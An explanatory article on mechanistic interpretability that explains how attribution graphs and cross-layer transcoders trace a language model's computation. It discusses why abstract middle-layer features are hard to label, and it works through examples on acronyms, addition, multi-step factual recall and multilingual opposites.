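# Abstract features in the middle of attribution graphs and why they are hard to label

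## What is an attribution graph made of?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes from one prompt to one next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the candidate next tokens, and the learned units between them, which researchers call features. Its arrows, or edges, show how strongly one node raises or lowers another's value. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave the graphs their present form. It includes graphs for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms a person can follow.

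Researchers give each feature in such a graph a label, a short description such as "digital" or "say DAG", because the graph can't be followed without them. Some features are quick to label because they respond to one word or make the model more likely to output one word. Others, common in the model's middle layers, are more abstract, and Ameisen and colleagues report that these take more work to label. This is partly because of how the graph is built.

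### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

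Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds its result to the list that was already there. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the list $\mathbf{x}$ at layer $l$ and token position $t$ changes in two steps:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}$$

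$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

Because every part only adds, the list at any layer is the embedding plus everything the earlier parts contributed. Researchers call this running list the residual stream and say that layers "read from" it and "write to" it. Addition matters later because a sum can be separated back into its terms.

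Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head first computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. It then takes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and passes it through a fixed matrix. Computing the pattern is non-linear, but with the pattern held fixed, the second step is linear, so doubling the input from the source positions doubles the head's output at the current position.

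The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons.

### From neurons to features

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. This makes neurons hard to use as the nodes in a graph of the computation, even though they look like the natural choice. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation in *circuit-tracer*, that training pressures models to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. A model can do this by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap, which is called superposition. Neurons are also often slightly above or below zero, so it is hard to say when one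 is "on".

A transcoder avoids both problems. It is a second network, with far more units than the MLP has inputs, which researchers train to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input. The training penalises the distance between the two outputs and the total activity of the transcoder's units. The second penalty keeps nearly all units at zero on any given token. The units that remain active are the features. Each has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the current residual stream, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

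Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether people can interpret features obtained this way. They took 50 random features from a transcoder on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and mixed them with 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, an older kind of network that reconstructs its own input. They then looked at the texts that activated each feature most, without knowing which network the feature came from. They saw an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features, a possible pattern in 8 and none in 1. For the autoencoder features, the counts were 38, 8 and 4. The sample is small, and seeing some pattern in a feature's strongest examples is a lenient test, but the results suggest that transcoder features are about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features.

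Transcoders are useful for drawing graphs because they replace the MLP. Sparse autoencoders describe the model's state before and after an MLP, so the path from one feature to the next still runs through the MLP's neurons. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder removes those neurons from the path.

### The cross-layer transcoder

With one transcoder per layer, the same concept tends to reappear across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. They suspect that models have to keep amplifying old information, because the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer and would otherwise drown it out.

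Their remedy is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations at that layer are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

where the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ are the encoder vectors. JumpReLU is a threshold function: a value above the threshold passes through unchanged and anything lower becomes zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then adds up contributions from the features of every layer so far:

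$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

A feature in layer 3 of an 18-layer model thus has a separate decoder vector for layer 3 and for each layer above it. CLTs therefore take a lot of compute to train, but their graphs have shorter paths. On one analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. With the CLT, the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features collapsed into features of the first layer.

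Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this shortening can make a graph less accurate. In the graph from the ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph is the less accurate of the two in that respect.

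The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and its reconstructions of the MLP outputs had an error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active and an error of 21.7%. Dictionaries trained outside Anthropic are smaller. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for the open model Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, which took 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

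### A stand-in for one prompt

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the CLT gives what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. That is impressive for such a large change, but explaining the replacement model doesn't explain much about the original if their predictions differ half the time.

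Each prompt therefore gets its own local replacement model, which differs from the replacement model in two ways. First, it holds attention patterns and normalisation factors (the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each part reads from it) fixed at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. Second, it adds an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction of it.

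The local replacement model's output now matches the original model's exactly, but the error terms guarantee this regardless of the CLT's quality. The paper compares the replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. Matching outputs don't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way, so the paper tests this separately by changing activations in the original model and observing the effects.

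Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation makes those steps linear. Since the MLPs are also gone, the only non-linear step left is the threshold on each feature.

Attribution graphs don't explain how a model directs its attention, because they hold its attention patterns fixed. One example prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has edges from "Sally" features to the output. The model presumably attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph omits this step, which is the interesting one. *CLT-Forge* still listed frozen attention among its limitations in 2026. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making the graphs, described them as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps, and that qualification is necessary.

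### Nodes and edges

*Circuit Tracing* distinguishes four types of node. Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt. Each feature node stands for a feature active at one token position, so the same feature can appear several times in one graph. Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens, and the method includes enough of them to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to ten. Error nodes stand for the part of each MLP's output that the CLT failed to reconstruct.

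Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Nobody knows what they represent, either. This is usually tolerable, but in the graph for one malware request disguised in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were error nodes, and the features behind the model's refusal could not be traced to their source.

An attribution graph omits features that are inactive on the prompt, even though a feature's inactivity sometimes explains the model's output. For example, Anthropic's researchers found that features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. When the suppression succeeds, an ordinary graph does not show the "can't answer" features.

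An edge runs from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$, and its size is the activation of the source times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight measures how well the thing the source writes matches the thing the target responds to. For two features it is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\text{enc},\,t}$$

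The formula takes the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, uses the matrix $J$ to map it to the target's layer and position, and compares the result with the target's encoder vector. $J$ includes every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but no path through another feature. The formula sums over layers because a CLT feature writes at several of them. In practice, a single backward pass from a target node gives the weights of all the edges into it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes.

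If the source and target are at the same token position and no attention head is between them, the weight is the same for every prompt and only the activation varies. Edges through attention also depend on the attention pattern, which changes with the prompt. This is one reason an attribution graph describes a single prompt rather than the model in general.

Since everything between features is linear, the incoming edges of a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Take a feature with a threshold of 1.0 and four incoming edges, with invented numbers:

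| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 4.0 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Feature Q | 3.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Embedding of a token | – | – | +0.7 |
| Error node | – | – | +0.3 |
| Sum | | | 1.8 |

The sum of 1.8 exceeds the threshold, so the feature is active with a value of 1.8. Feature P raises the sum, Q lowers it, and 0.3 comes from an unidentified source. If P's activation is halved, its edge shrinks to 1.0 and the sum falls to 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off. The edges therefore explain exactly why the feature has this value on this prompt, but they are a less reliable guide to what would happen if something changed.

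An edge covers only the direct effect. When P influences the output through other features, the influence appears as a path of several edges.

### Pruning

Only about a hundred features are active on a typical token, yet even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of which hardly matter. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their total direct and indirect influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for roughly 80% of it. They then prune the remaining edges in a similar way. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, while reducing the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

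*Circuit Tracing* chose its cut-offs by hand to keep graphs to a manageable size. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) uses the same 80% cut-off for nodes, but 95% for edges, where *Circuit Tracing* used about 98%. The choice of cut-off greatly changes the graph for another made-up organisation, the International Advanced Security Group, which has 236 nodes at 95%, 55 at the usual 80% and 27 at 70%. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, falls from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.58. A graph of 55 nodes is small. Pruned graphs often have tens of thousands of edges and hundreds of nodes, and each node needs a label.

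### The graph for "DAG"

The main worked example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The organisation does not exist, so the model cannot have memorised its acronym. The 18-layer model still continues with "DAG", with 99.2% probability.

The graph starts from the words in the prompt. At the position of "Digital", three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, so the three features are drawn as one box, called a supernode. "Analytics" and "Group" have their own boxes.

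The next group of features is at the last position, above the "N". Their labels are "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G", where the underscore stands for any single letter. Each promotes continuations with the given letter in the given place. For example, attention heads carry information from the position of "Analytics" to the final position, where the MLPs amplify it into "say _A". Then "say D_" and "say _A" feed "say DA_", which feeds "say DAG", which raises the logit of the output. "Say _G" also contributes along this path.

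Other features respond to being inside an acronym or to an N at the start of one, and both kinds push the output towards "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence. The paper suggests that it may act mainly through the attention patterns, where the method cannot trace its effect.

This is the simplified diagram, and it makes a pleasing ladder from words to letters to acronym. The full graph is less orderly. The viewer lists the following among the edges into one of the "say DA_" features:

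| Source | Layer | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| "digital" | 1 | +0.098 |
| "analyses" | 1 | +0.083 |
| Error node at "N" | 12 | +0.071 |
| "say D_" | 11 | +0.054 |
| "say _A" | 13 | +0.038 |
| Embedding of "Digital" | – | +0.006 |
| "say a short acronym" | 12 | −0.020 |

The two largest edges into this feature come directly from word features in layer 1 and skip the letter features. Four features in the "Analytics" box together contribute 0.251 to "say DA_", compared with 0.038 from "say _A". So the path through the letter features exists, but much of the input bypasses it. The third-largest edge comes from an error node, so even in the showcase example a fair part of what activates this feature has no description. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts a public version of the viewer, treats such graphs as hypotheses to test with interventions, and *Circuit Tracing* tests this one by suppressing its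 boxes in turn.

The terms "input feature" and "output feature" each have two meanings, which can confuse newcomers. When researchers label features, an input feature is one that responds to particular tokens in the text, like "digital", and an output feature is one that promotes particular next tokens, like "say DAG". But when a user clicks on a node in the viewer, the lists headed "Input Features" and "Output Features" show the nodes upstream and downstream of it. The "Input Features" of "say DA_" include error nodes and embeddings, which are not features, and "say D_", which is an output feature in the first sense because it promotes a next token.

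## What separates input features, output features and abstract features?

Every feature has inputs that activate it and outputs that it promotes. A full description would cover both, but labels are too short for that. The label "Digital" describes only what activates its feature, and the label "say DAG" describes only what its feature promotes.

Researchers can label an input feature from the tokens that activate it alone, and an output feature from the next tokens it promotes alone. In either case, Ameisen and colleagues allow a single token or a group of closely related tokens. Input features are common in early layers and output features in late ones.

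The paper defines abstract features only as those that are neither input nor output features. Neither a list of the tokens an abstract feature is active on nor a list of the next tokens it promotes explains it on its own. A researcher has to look at the wider context of each example, compare the two lists, or check which other features the feature connects to.

### Labels that need only one side

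The "digital" feature is the simplest case. Researchers study a feature through a visualization that shows text excerpts on which it is active and highlights the tokens responsible. For this feature, Ameisen and colleagues found only "digital" and similar words, such as "digitize", highlighted. These highlights are enough to label the feature, whatever it promotes. In the graph for "DAG", it helps produce the letter D. On another prompt, it might contribute to a sentence about cameras, and "digital" would still be the right label.

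Another of the paper's examples is a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for the sum 36+59. It is active on tokens that end in the digit 6, and also on "six" and "June", presumably because June is the sixth month. The paper counts it as an input feature, which seems reasonable, since a list of its tokens is enough to find the pattern. But "June" and "36" share no spelling, and a person sees the connection only after thinking of months as numbers. If the feature were also active on hexagons and insect legs, it would be hard to say whether its tokens were still "closely related".

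The "say dag" feature, by contrast, is active on several largely unrelated tokens, but in each example the text continues with "dag". (The model's tokenizer handles capitals separately, so "dag" and "DAG" are the same token here.) The excerpts in the viewer include "Aquadag", a conductive coating, "Mesdag", the name of a Dutch museum, and "Riksdag", the Swedish parliament. Someone looking only at the highlighted tokens would see fragments such as "Mes" and "Riks" and find no pattern.

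The visualization also lists the feature's logit effects, which are the next tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, excluding its effects through later features. "Dag" is at the top of that list, which matches the examples. But some of the feature's weaker examples are words ending in "weg", such as "Spoorweg", Dutch for railway, and "weg" is also one of the ten tokens it promotes most. So "say dag" is a good label when the feature is strongly active but only approximate otherwise.

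The label also leaves out what activates the feature. The letter features that feed it in the acronym graph have nothing to do with coatings or parliaments. This omission is usually acceptable, because the graph's edges show what activates the feature on the prompt in question.

### An output feature that is harder to read

Some output features are harder to label than "say dag". On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence, and one of the features that contribute to this answer promotes the names of sports in general. Ameisen and colleagues use this feature to show how labelling an output feature can go wrong.

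The list of promoted tokens contains "lac", the first token of "lacrosse", which the tokenizer splits into pieces. A researcher who doesn't know this may mistake "lac" for noise or a French word, and lose confidence in the label "sports".

The activating examples can mislead as well. For a feature that promotes the names of sports, the token after the highlighted one often isn't a sport, although a sport could plausibly have come there. Suppose a text reads "she spent her weekends playing with her cousins". The feature could well be active on "playing", because the model spreads its probability over several continuations, including "tennis". So the researcher has to consider what might have come next, which takes more judgement than reading the actual next token.

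This feature still counts as an output feature because one side describes it. But "easy to label" covers a range, from features with a single token at the top of a list to features whose category the reader has to reconstruct from fragments.

### A middle layer, a middle step and an abstract meaning

Abstract features are common in middle layers, and they often lie in the middle of a path from prompt to output. But a feature can be in a middle layer without being in the middle of a path, and vice versa.

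A feature's layer is only where it reads from the residual stream, so it doesn't reliably indicate the feature's role. In the viewer's data for the acronym graph, a feature labeled "Digital in compound nouns" reads at layer 9 of 18, halfway up, although its label is about one word. Features for the start of an acronym already appear in layers 2 to 5, although no particular word describes them. In the basketball graph, a feature in layer 1 already picks out the pair of tokens "Michael Jordan". Features in the cross-layer transcoder can also write to any later layer, so one that reads halfway up may have most of its effect near the output.

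"Early", "middle" and "late" also depend on which blocks or layers a study counts. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced features through FLUX.1, an image generator, and compared an early, a middle and a late block. The late block is the last of 19 that process text and image separately, but another 38 blocks follow it. The three-way division also relies on there being tokens at both ends of the model. An image generator of this kind has no next token, so it can't have output features in the sense used for language models.

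Whether a feature is an intermediate step depends on the prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found "Texas" features on the path from Dallas to Austin. The word "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so on this path the features are an intermediate step between the input and the output. That doesn't make them hard to label, because a label comes from a feature's activity over many texts, and plenty of texts mention Texas outright.

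The same paper has a better-documented case in its study of rhyming poems. Before Haiku starts a new line, features for possible rhyme words are sometimes active at the line break, where none of those words is present. One such feature is "green". In other texts, it is active on the word "green" in a variety of contexts, including misspellings, so it is as easy to label as "digital" even though it is an intermediate step in the poem.

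A feature can also affect the output directly even when no single kind of token describes it. In the acronym graph, features for being inside an acronym have edges straight to the "DAG" output.

An abstract feature can detect something simple. One of the paper's abstract features is active on the first letter or two of an unfinished acronym in brackets. It counts as abstract because the letters and the acronyms vary from one example to the next. A feature active only on the word "justice" would be an input feature, even though justice is an abstract idea.

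### Scoring the two sides

Ameisen and colleagues sorted features by reading them and did not publish how many fall into each class. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) quantified a similar distinction in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They wanted to know which features are useful for steering, which means changing a feature's activation to push the model's text towards a chosen topic. Their features come from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of two of Google's open Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 features from each layer, for a total of 2,600 from the smaller model and 4,200 from the larger.

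Both of their scores start with a list $L$ of the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes most. They obtain it with the logit lens, which normalises the vector and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the model's final residual stream into logits.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and pick the most strongly activating token from each. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in $L$:

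$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

With 45 sentences, for example, 37 matches would give a score of 0.822.

The output score requires an intervention. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and the researchers raise the feature's activation by ten times the activation of the most active feature. They then find the token from $L$ that ranks highest in the model's prediction. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

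$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

The vocabulary is so large that the bracketed term is close to 1 for any token near the top. The score is therefore roughly the probability of the feature's best token under the intervention.

Some of their features, with the scores they received:

| Layer | Tokens at the top of the list | Input score | Output score |
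|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "primary" | 0.822 | 0.000005 |
| 11 | "engineers", "engineer" | 0.756 | 0 |
| 18 | "contact" | 0.867 | 0.215 |
| 18 | "activism", "activists" | 0.023 | 0.142 |
| 19 | "profile" | 0.023 | 0.734 |
| 22 | "hair" | 0 | 0.808 |

The difference is visible in the text models write. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "hair" feature by a suitable amount, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. The "primary" feature had no visible effect at low or medium strength. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as though the last word it had read were "primary". Amplifying an input feature can change the output, but the model then writes whatever normally follows the word that the feature detects.

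The scores also change with depth as expected. In the first half of both models, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores fall to near zero and output scores rise. Between these regions both scores are low, and Arad and colleagues suggest that features there may play intermediate roles. This agrees with the observations on Anthropic's models, although the models and the method of finding features are different.

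Not every feature with two low scores is abstract. The input score compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens it promotes, but does not measure whether the activating tokens resemble one another. For example, a feature that is active only on "digital" and promotes only acronyms beginning with D would have an input score of zero, but it would be easy to label.

The output score has a similar gap because it uses the probability of a single token. If a feature for sports gives 20 sports a probability of 5% each, the next token is certain to be a sport, but the feature's score is only about 0.05. The "activism" feature in the table may be a mild case of this. Its list covers activists and protests, and the steered text is about a movement for civil activism and peace, but its output score is 0.142, far below that of "profile".

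It is also unclear how well the scores carry over to attribution graphs. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so a feature that detects "primary" is likely to write something close to "primary" back into the residual stream. A transcoder imitates an MLP, whose output may be quite different from its input, so its features will probably have lower input scores, even when they are easy to name. Arad and colleagues list their restriction to the residual stream as a limitation.

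### A matter of degree

Arad and colleagues found that most features have a high input score and an output score near zero, or the reverse, so the two types are distinct at the extremes. But the scores vary continuously instead of forming separate clumps, and no natural cut-off separates an output feature from a feature that happens to promote something. Even a cut-off of 0.01 on the output score removed about 60% of the sample.

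Some features score high as both input and output features. The "contact" feature is active on the word "contact" and also promotes certain tokens, chiefly "lenses". Another, in layer 20, is active on "mission" and leads the model to write "statement". These features detect a word and promote the one that usually follows it, so a researcher could label them by their inputs or their outputs. They occur at very different depths. The examples from the smaller model are in layers 3, 13, 17, 18 and 20.

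Late layers are mixed too, and many of their features have little effect on the tokens they are supposed to promote. Arad and colleagues measured steering by counting how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average count was about 0.8 for features from roughly the last 40% of each model. It rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only the features with the highest output scores.

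The border between output features and abstract features is the least clear. Ameisen and colleagues include among their abstract examples a feature they label "say _D", for acronyms with D as the second letter. The label has the same form as "say dag", and many of the tokens the feature promotes do have D in second place. Others don't, and the researchers also needed the activating examples to settle on the label. A feature that promoted the same letter a little more consistently could have been classed as an output feature.

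## Why does a model need features between its input and its output?

A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above its threshold. A single step of this kind can't do some simple tasks, such as recognising that two numbers add up to 5, so a model that does arithmetic needs features between its input and its output. Other tasks could be done in one step, but interventions suggest that models often use intermediate steps for them anyway.

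### What one step can't compute

Suppose a feature at the "=" in "1+4=" reads the two numbers directly. Attention heads have copied information about each number to that position, and each number makes its own contribution to the feature's total. If $u(a)$ is the contribution of the first number, $v(b)$ that of the second and $c$ a constant, the total before the threshold is

$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

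A general "sum is 5" feature has to be active for both 1+4 and 2+3. Adding those two totals gives

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

The totals for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same number as the totals for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. Suppose the feature is active above a threshold of 1, and the totals for 1+4 and 2+3 are 1.2 and 1.4. The totals for 1+3 and 2+4 must then also add up to 2.6, so at least one of them is 1.3 or more. The feature is therefore active for 1+3, which is 4, or for 2+4, which is 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, and no choice of weights or threshold avoids it.

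The argument assumes that the contributions add and that neither number affects the other's contribution. An attribution graph guarantees this for one prompt by freezing attention and normalisation, but the argument compares four prompts, so attention and normalisation need to stay the same across all four. A real model could attend more strongly to the "4" when the first number is 1, and the equation would then fail. The constraint applies only to single features, not whole layers. Several features in one layer can together write the correct sum into the residual stream, but a feature that responds to that sum has to come later.

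A single step can check two conditions at once. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.6 when the first number ends in 6 and another 0.6 when the second ends in 9, it is active only when both conditions hold. Ameisen and colleagues call features like this lookup table features and write this one as "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digits. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can then add up the outputs of "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and so on. The constraint no longer prevents this, because each output already depends on both numbers.

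The same reasoning applies to the approximate size of a sum. One step can detect that a sum is above 90, but not that it lies between 88 and 96. A feature active for both 40+50 and 50+40 would also have to be active for 40+40 or 50+50, whose sums of 80 and 100 are outside that range.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They ran all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activation at the "=". Within this narrow task, that record describes each feature completely, so the labels are unusually reliable. The researchers had mislabelled some of the same features when they relied on ordinary text examples.

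The graph contains three main pathways. One computes the final digit, and the other two estimate the size of the answer at different levels of precision. In simplified form:

| | Features for each number | Lookup feature | Sum feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final digit | "ends in 6", "ends in 9" | "_6 + _9" | "sum ends in 5" |
| Size | "near 36", "near 60" | "near 36 + near 60" | "sum near 92" |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The pathways meet in a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes that answer. Almost none of the features represent the full solution before the last layers.

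To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their original activation. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole final-digit pathway but left the size pathway mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as though it had kept the tens digit and taken the last digit from 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. So the results support the separation between the pathways better than they support the 9+9 explanation.

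The lookup features may also be more complicated than the derivation suggests. Lindsey and colleagues describe the "_6 + _9" feature as active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, in either order. The parallelogram constraint implies that a feature active for both 6+9 and 9+6 must also be active for 6+6 or 9+9. If this feature is active for neither, the model doesn't compute it in a single step from separate contributions from the two numbers.

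Intermediate features are also useful because the model can reuse them. Lindsey and colleagues found the same "_6 + _9" lookup feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a start time at minute 6, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the citation's year, the model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

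In the citation, suppressing the lookup feature changed the predicted year mainly by weakening the later sum features, and had only a weak direct effect. So a feature can matter a great deal to the answer even if it barely promotes that answer directly.

Sometimes a model needs the result of a step but shouldn't output it. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku answers 27. By default, its features for 4+5 make the output "9" more likely. When features that respond to the kind of expression are active, the 4+5 features also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate value.

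### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The parallelogram constraint doesn't explain why a model would need a Texas feature to get from Dallas to Austin. A single feature could detect that the prompt mentions Dallas and asks for a capital, which is a pair of conditions like "_6 + _9", and promote "Austin".

A model that answered each question about each city directly would need a separate feature for every combination. For 20 Texan cities and 5 questions about their state, that is 100 features. With an intermediate feature for Texas, the model needs only about 25, one for each city and one for each question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, makes the similar point that a common format lets a model write an intermediate result once and have many later processes read it.

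Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Haiku takes the intermediate step on the Dallas prompt. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin" features.

If this is right, it should be possible to disrupt each route separately. When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital" itself, the model continued with something other than a capital.

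In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". Inhibiting a feature can change an answer just by disturbing the model, but that wouldn't explain why the model gave California's capital. Some swaps needed much stronger activation, particularly those that replaced Texas with something other than a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

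The result extends beyond Haiku and this prompt. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) found that Gemma-2-2B had a group of features for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 similar prompts, and they confirmed by steering that these groups affected the answer.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) made a similar swap in a model that reads images. The researchers showed it a Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. When they changed the components related to the country, the answer went from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The same kind of change failed when the question asked for the capital's airport code, so changing an intermediate concept doesn't reliably change everything that depends on it.

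Lindsey and colleagues report that Haiku also uses a more direct route alongside the two-step reasoning, as if it had memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin. The swap shows that the state features can determine the answer, but not how much each route contributes without the swap.

### One operation in three languages

Sharing features saves even more work when a model handles many languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs share features for smallness, for opposites and for saying something large, while other features track the language of the prompt. Without shared features, the model would need to learn about opposites three times, once for each language.

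The features for opposites are good examples of abstract features. They are in the middle layers, at the last token of the prompt, and become active just before the model gives the opposite of a recent adjective. The adjective and its opposite could be almost anything, so neither word describes the feature.

The researchers changed each part of the computation separately:

| Part changed | Where the features are | Result |
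|---|---|---|
| Opposite → synonym | middle layers, last token | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" → "hot" | early layers, at the word "small" | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| One language → another | early layers, last token | the answer in the new language |

In the first two experiments, the substituted features came from an English prompt but also worked in French and Chinese, which is strong evidence that the languages share them. However, the synonym features needed six times their normal activation, and the answer started to change only at about four times, so the experiment shows what these features can do far above their usual range.

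The sharing is also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The "say large" features also favor English, often promoting "large" or "big" more directly than the equivalent words in other languages, which depend more on language-specific output features.

To see whether the pattern holds beyond these prompts, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they collected the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph, $F_1$, and the set active anywhere in its translation, $F_2$. They measured the overlap as

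$$\frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

For example, if 200 features were active on the English text, 150 on the French and 70 on both, the overlap would be 70/280, or 0.25. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers compared each result with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

The first and last layers were highly language-specific, while the middle layers shared more features across languages. Haiku shared more than the 18-layer model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. This pattern across layers fits the idea that early layers turn the words of a particular language into more general concepts, and late layers turn concepts back into words. In the French graph, for example, the pieces of "contraire" activate multilingual features for opposites.

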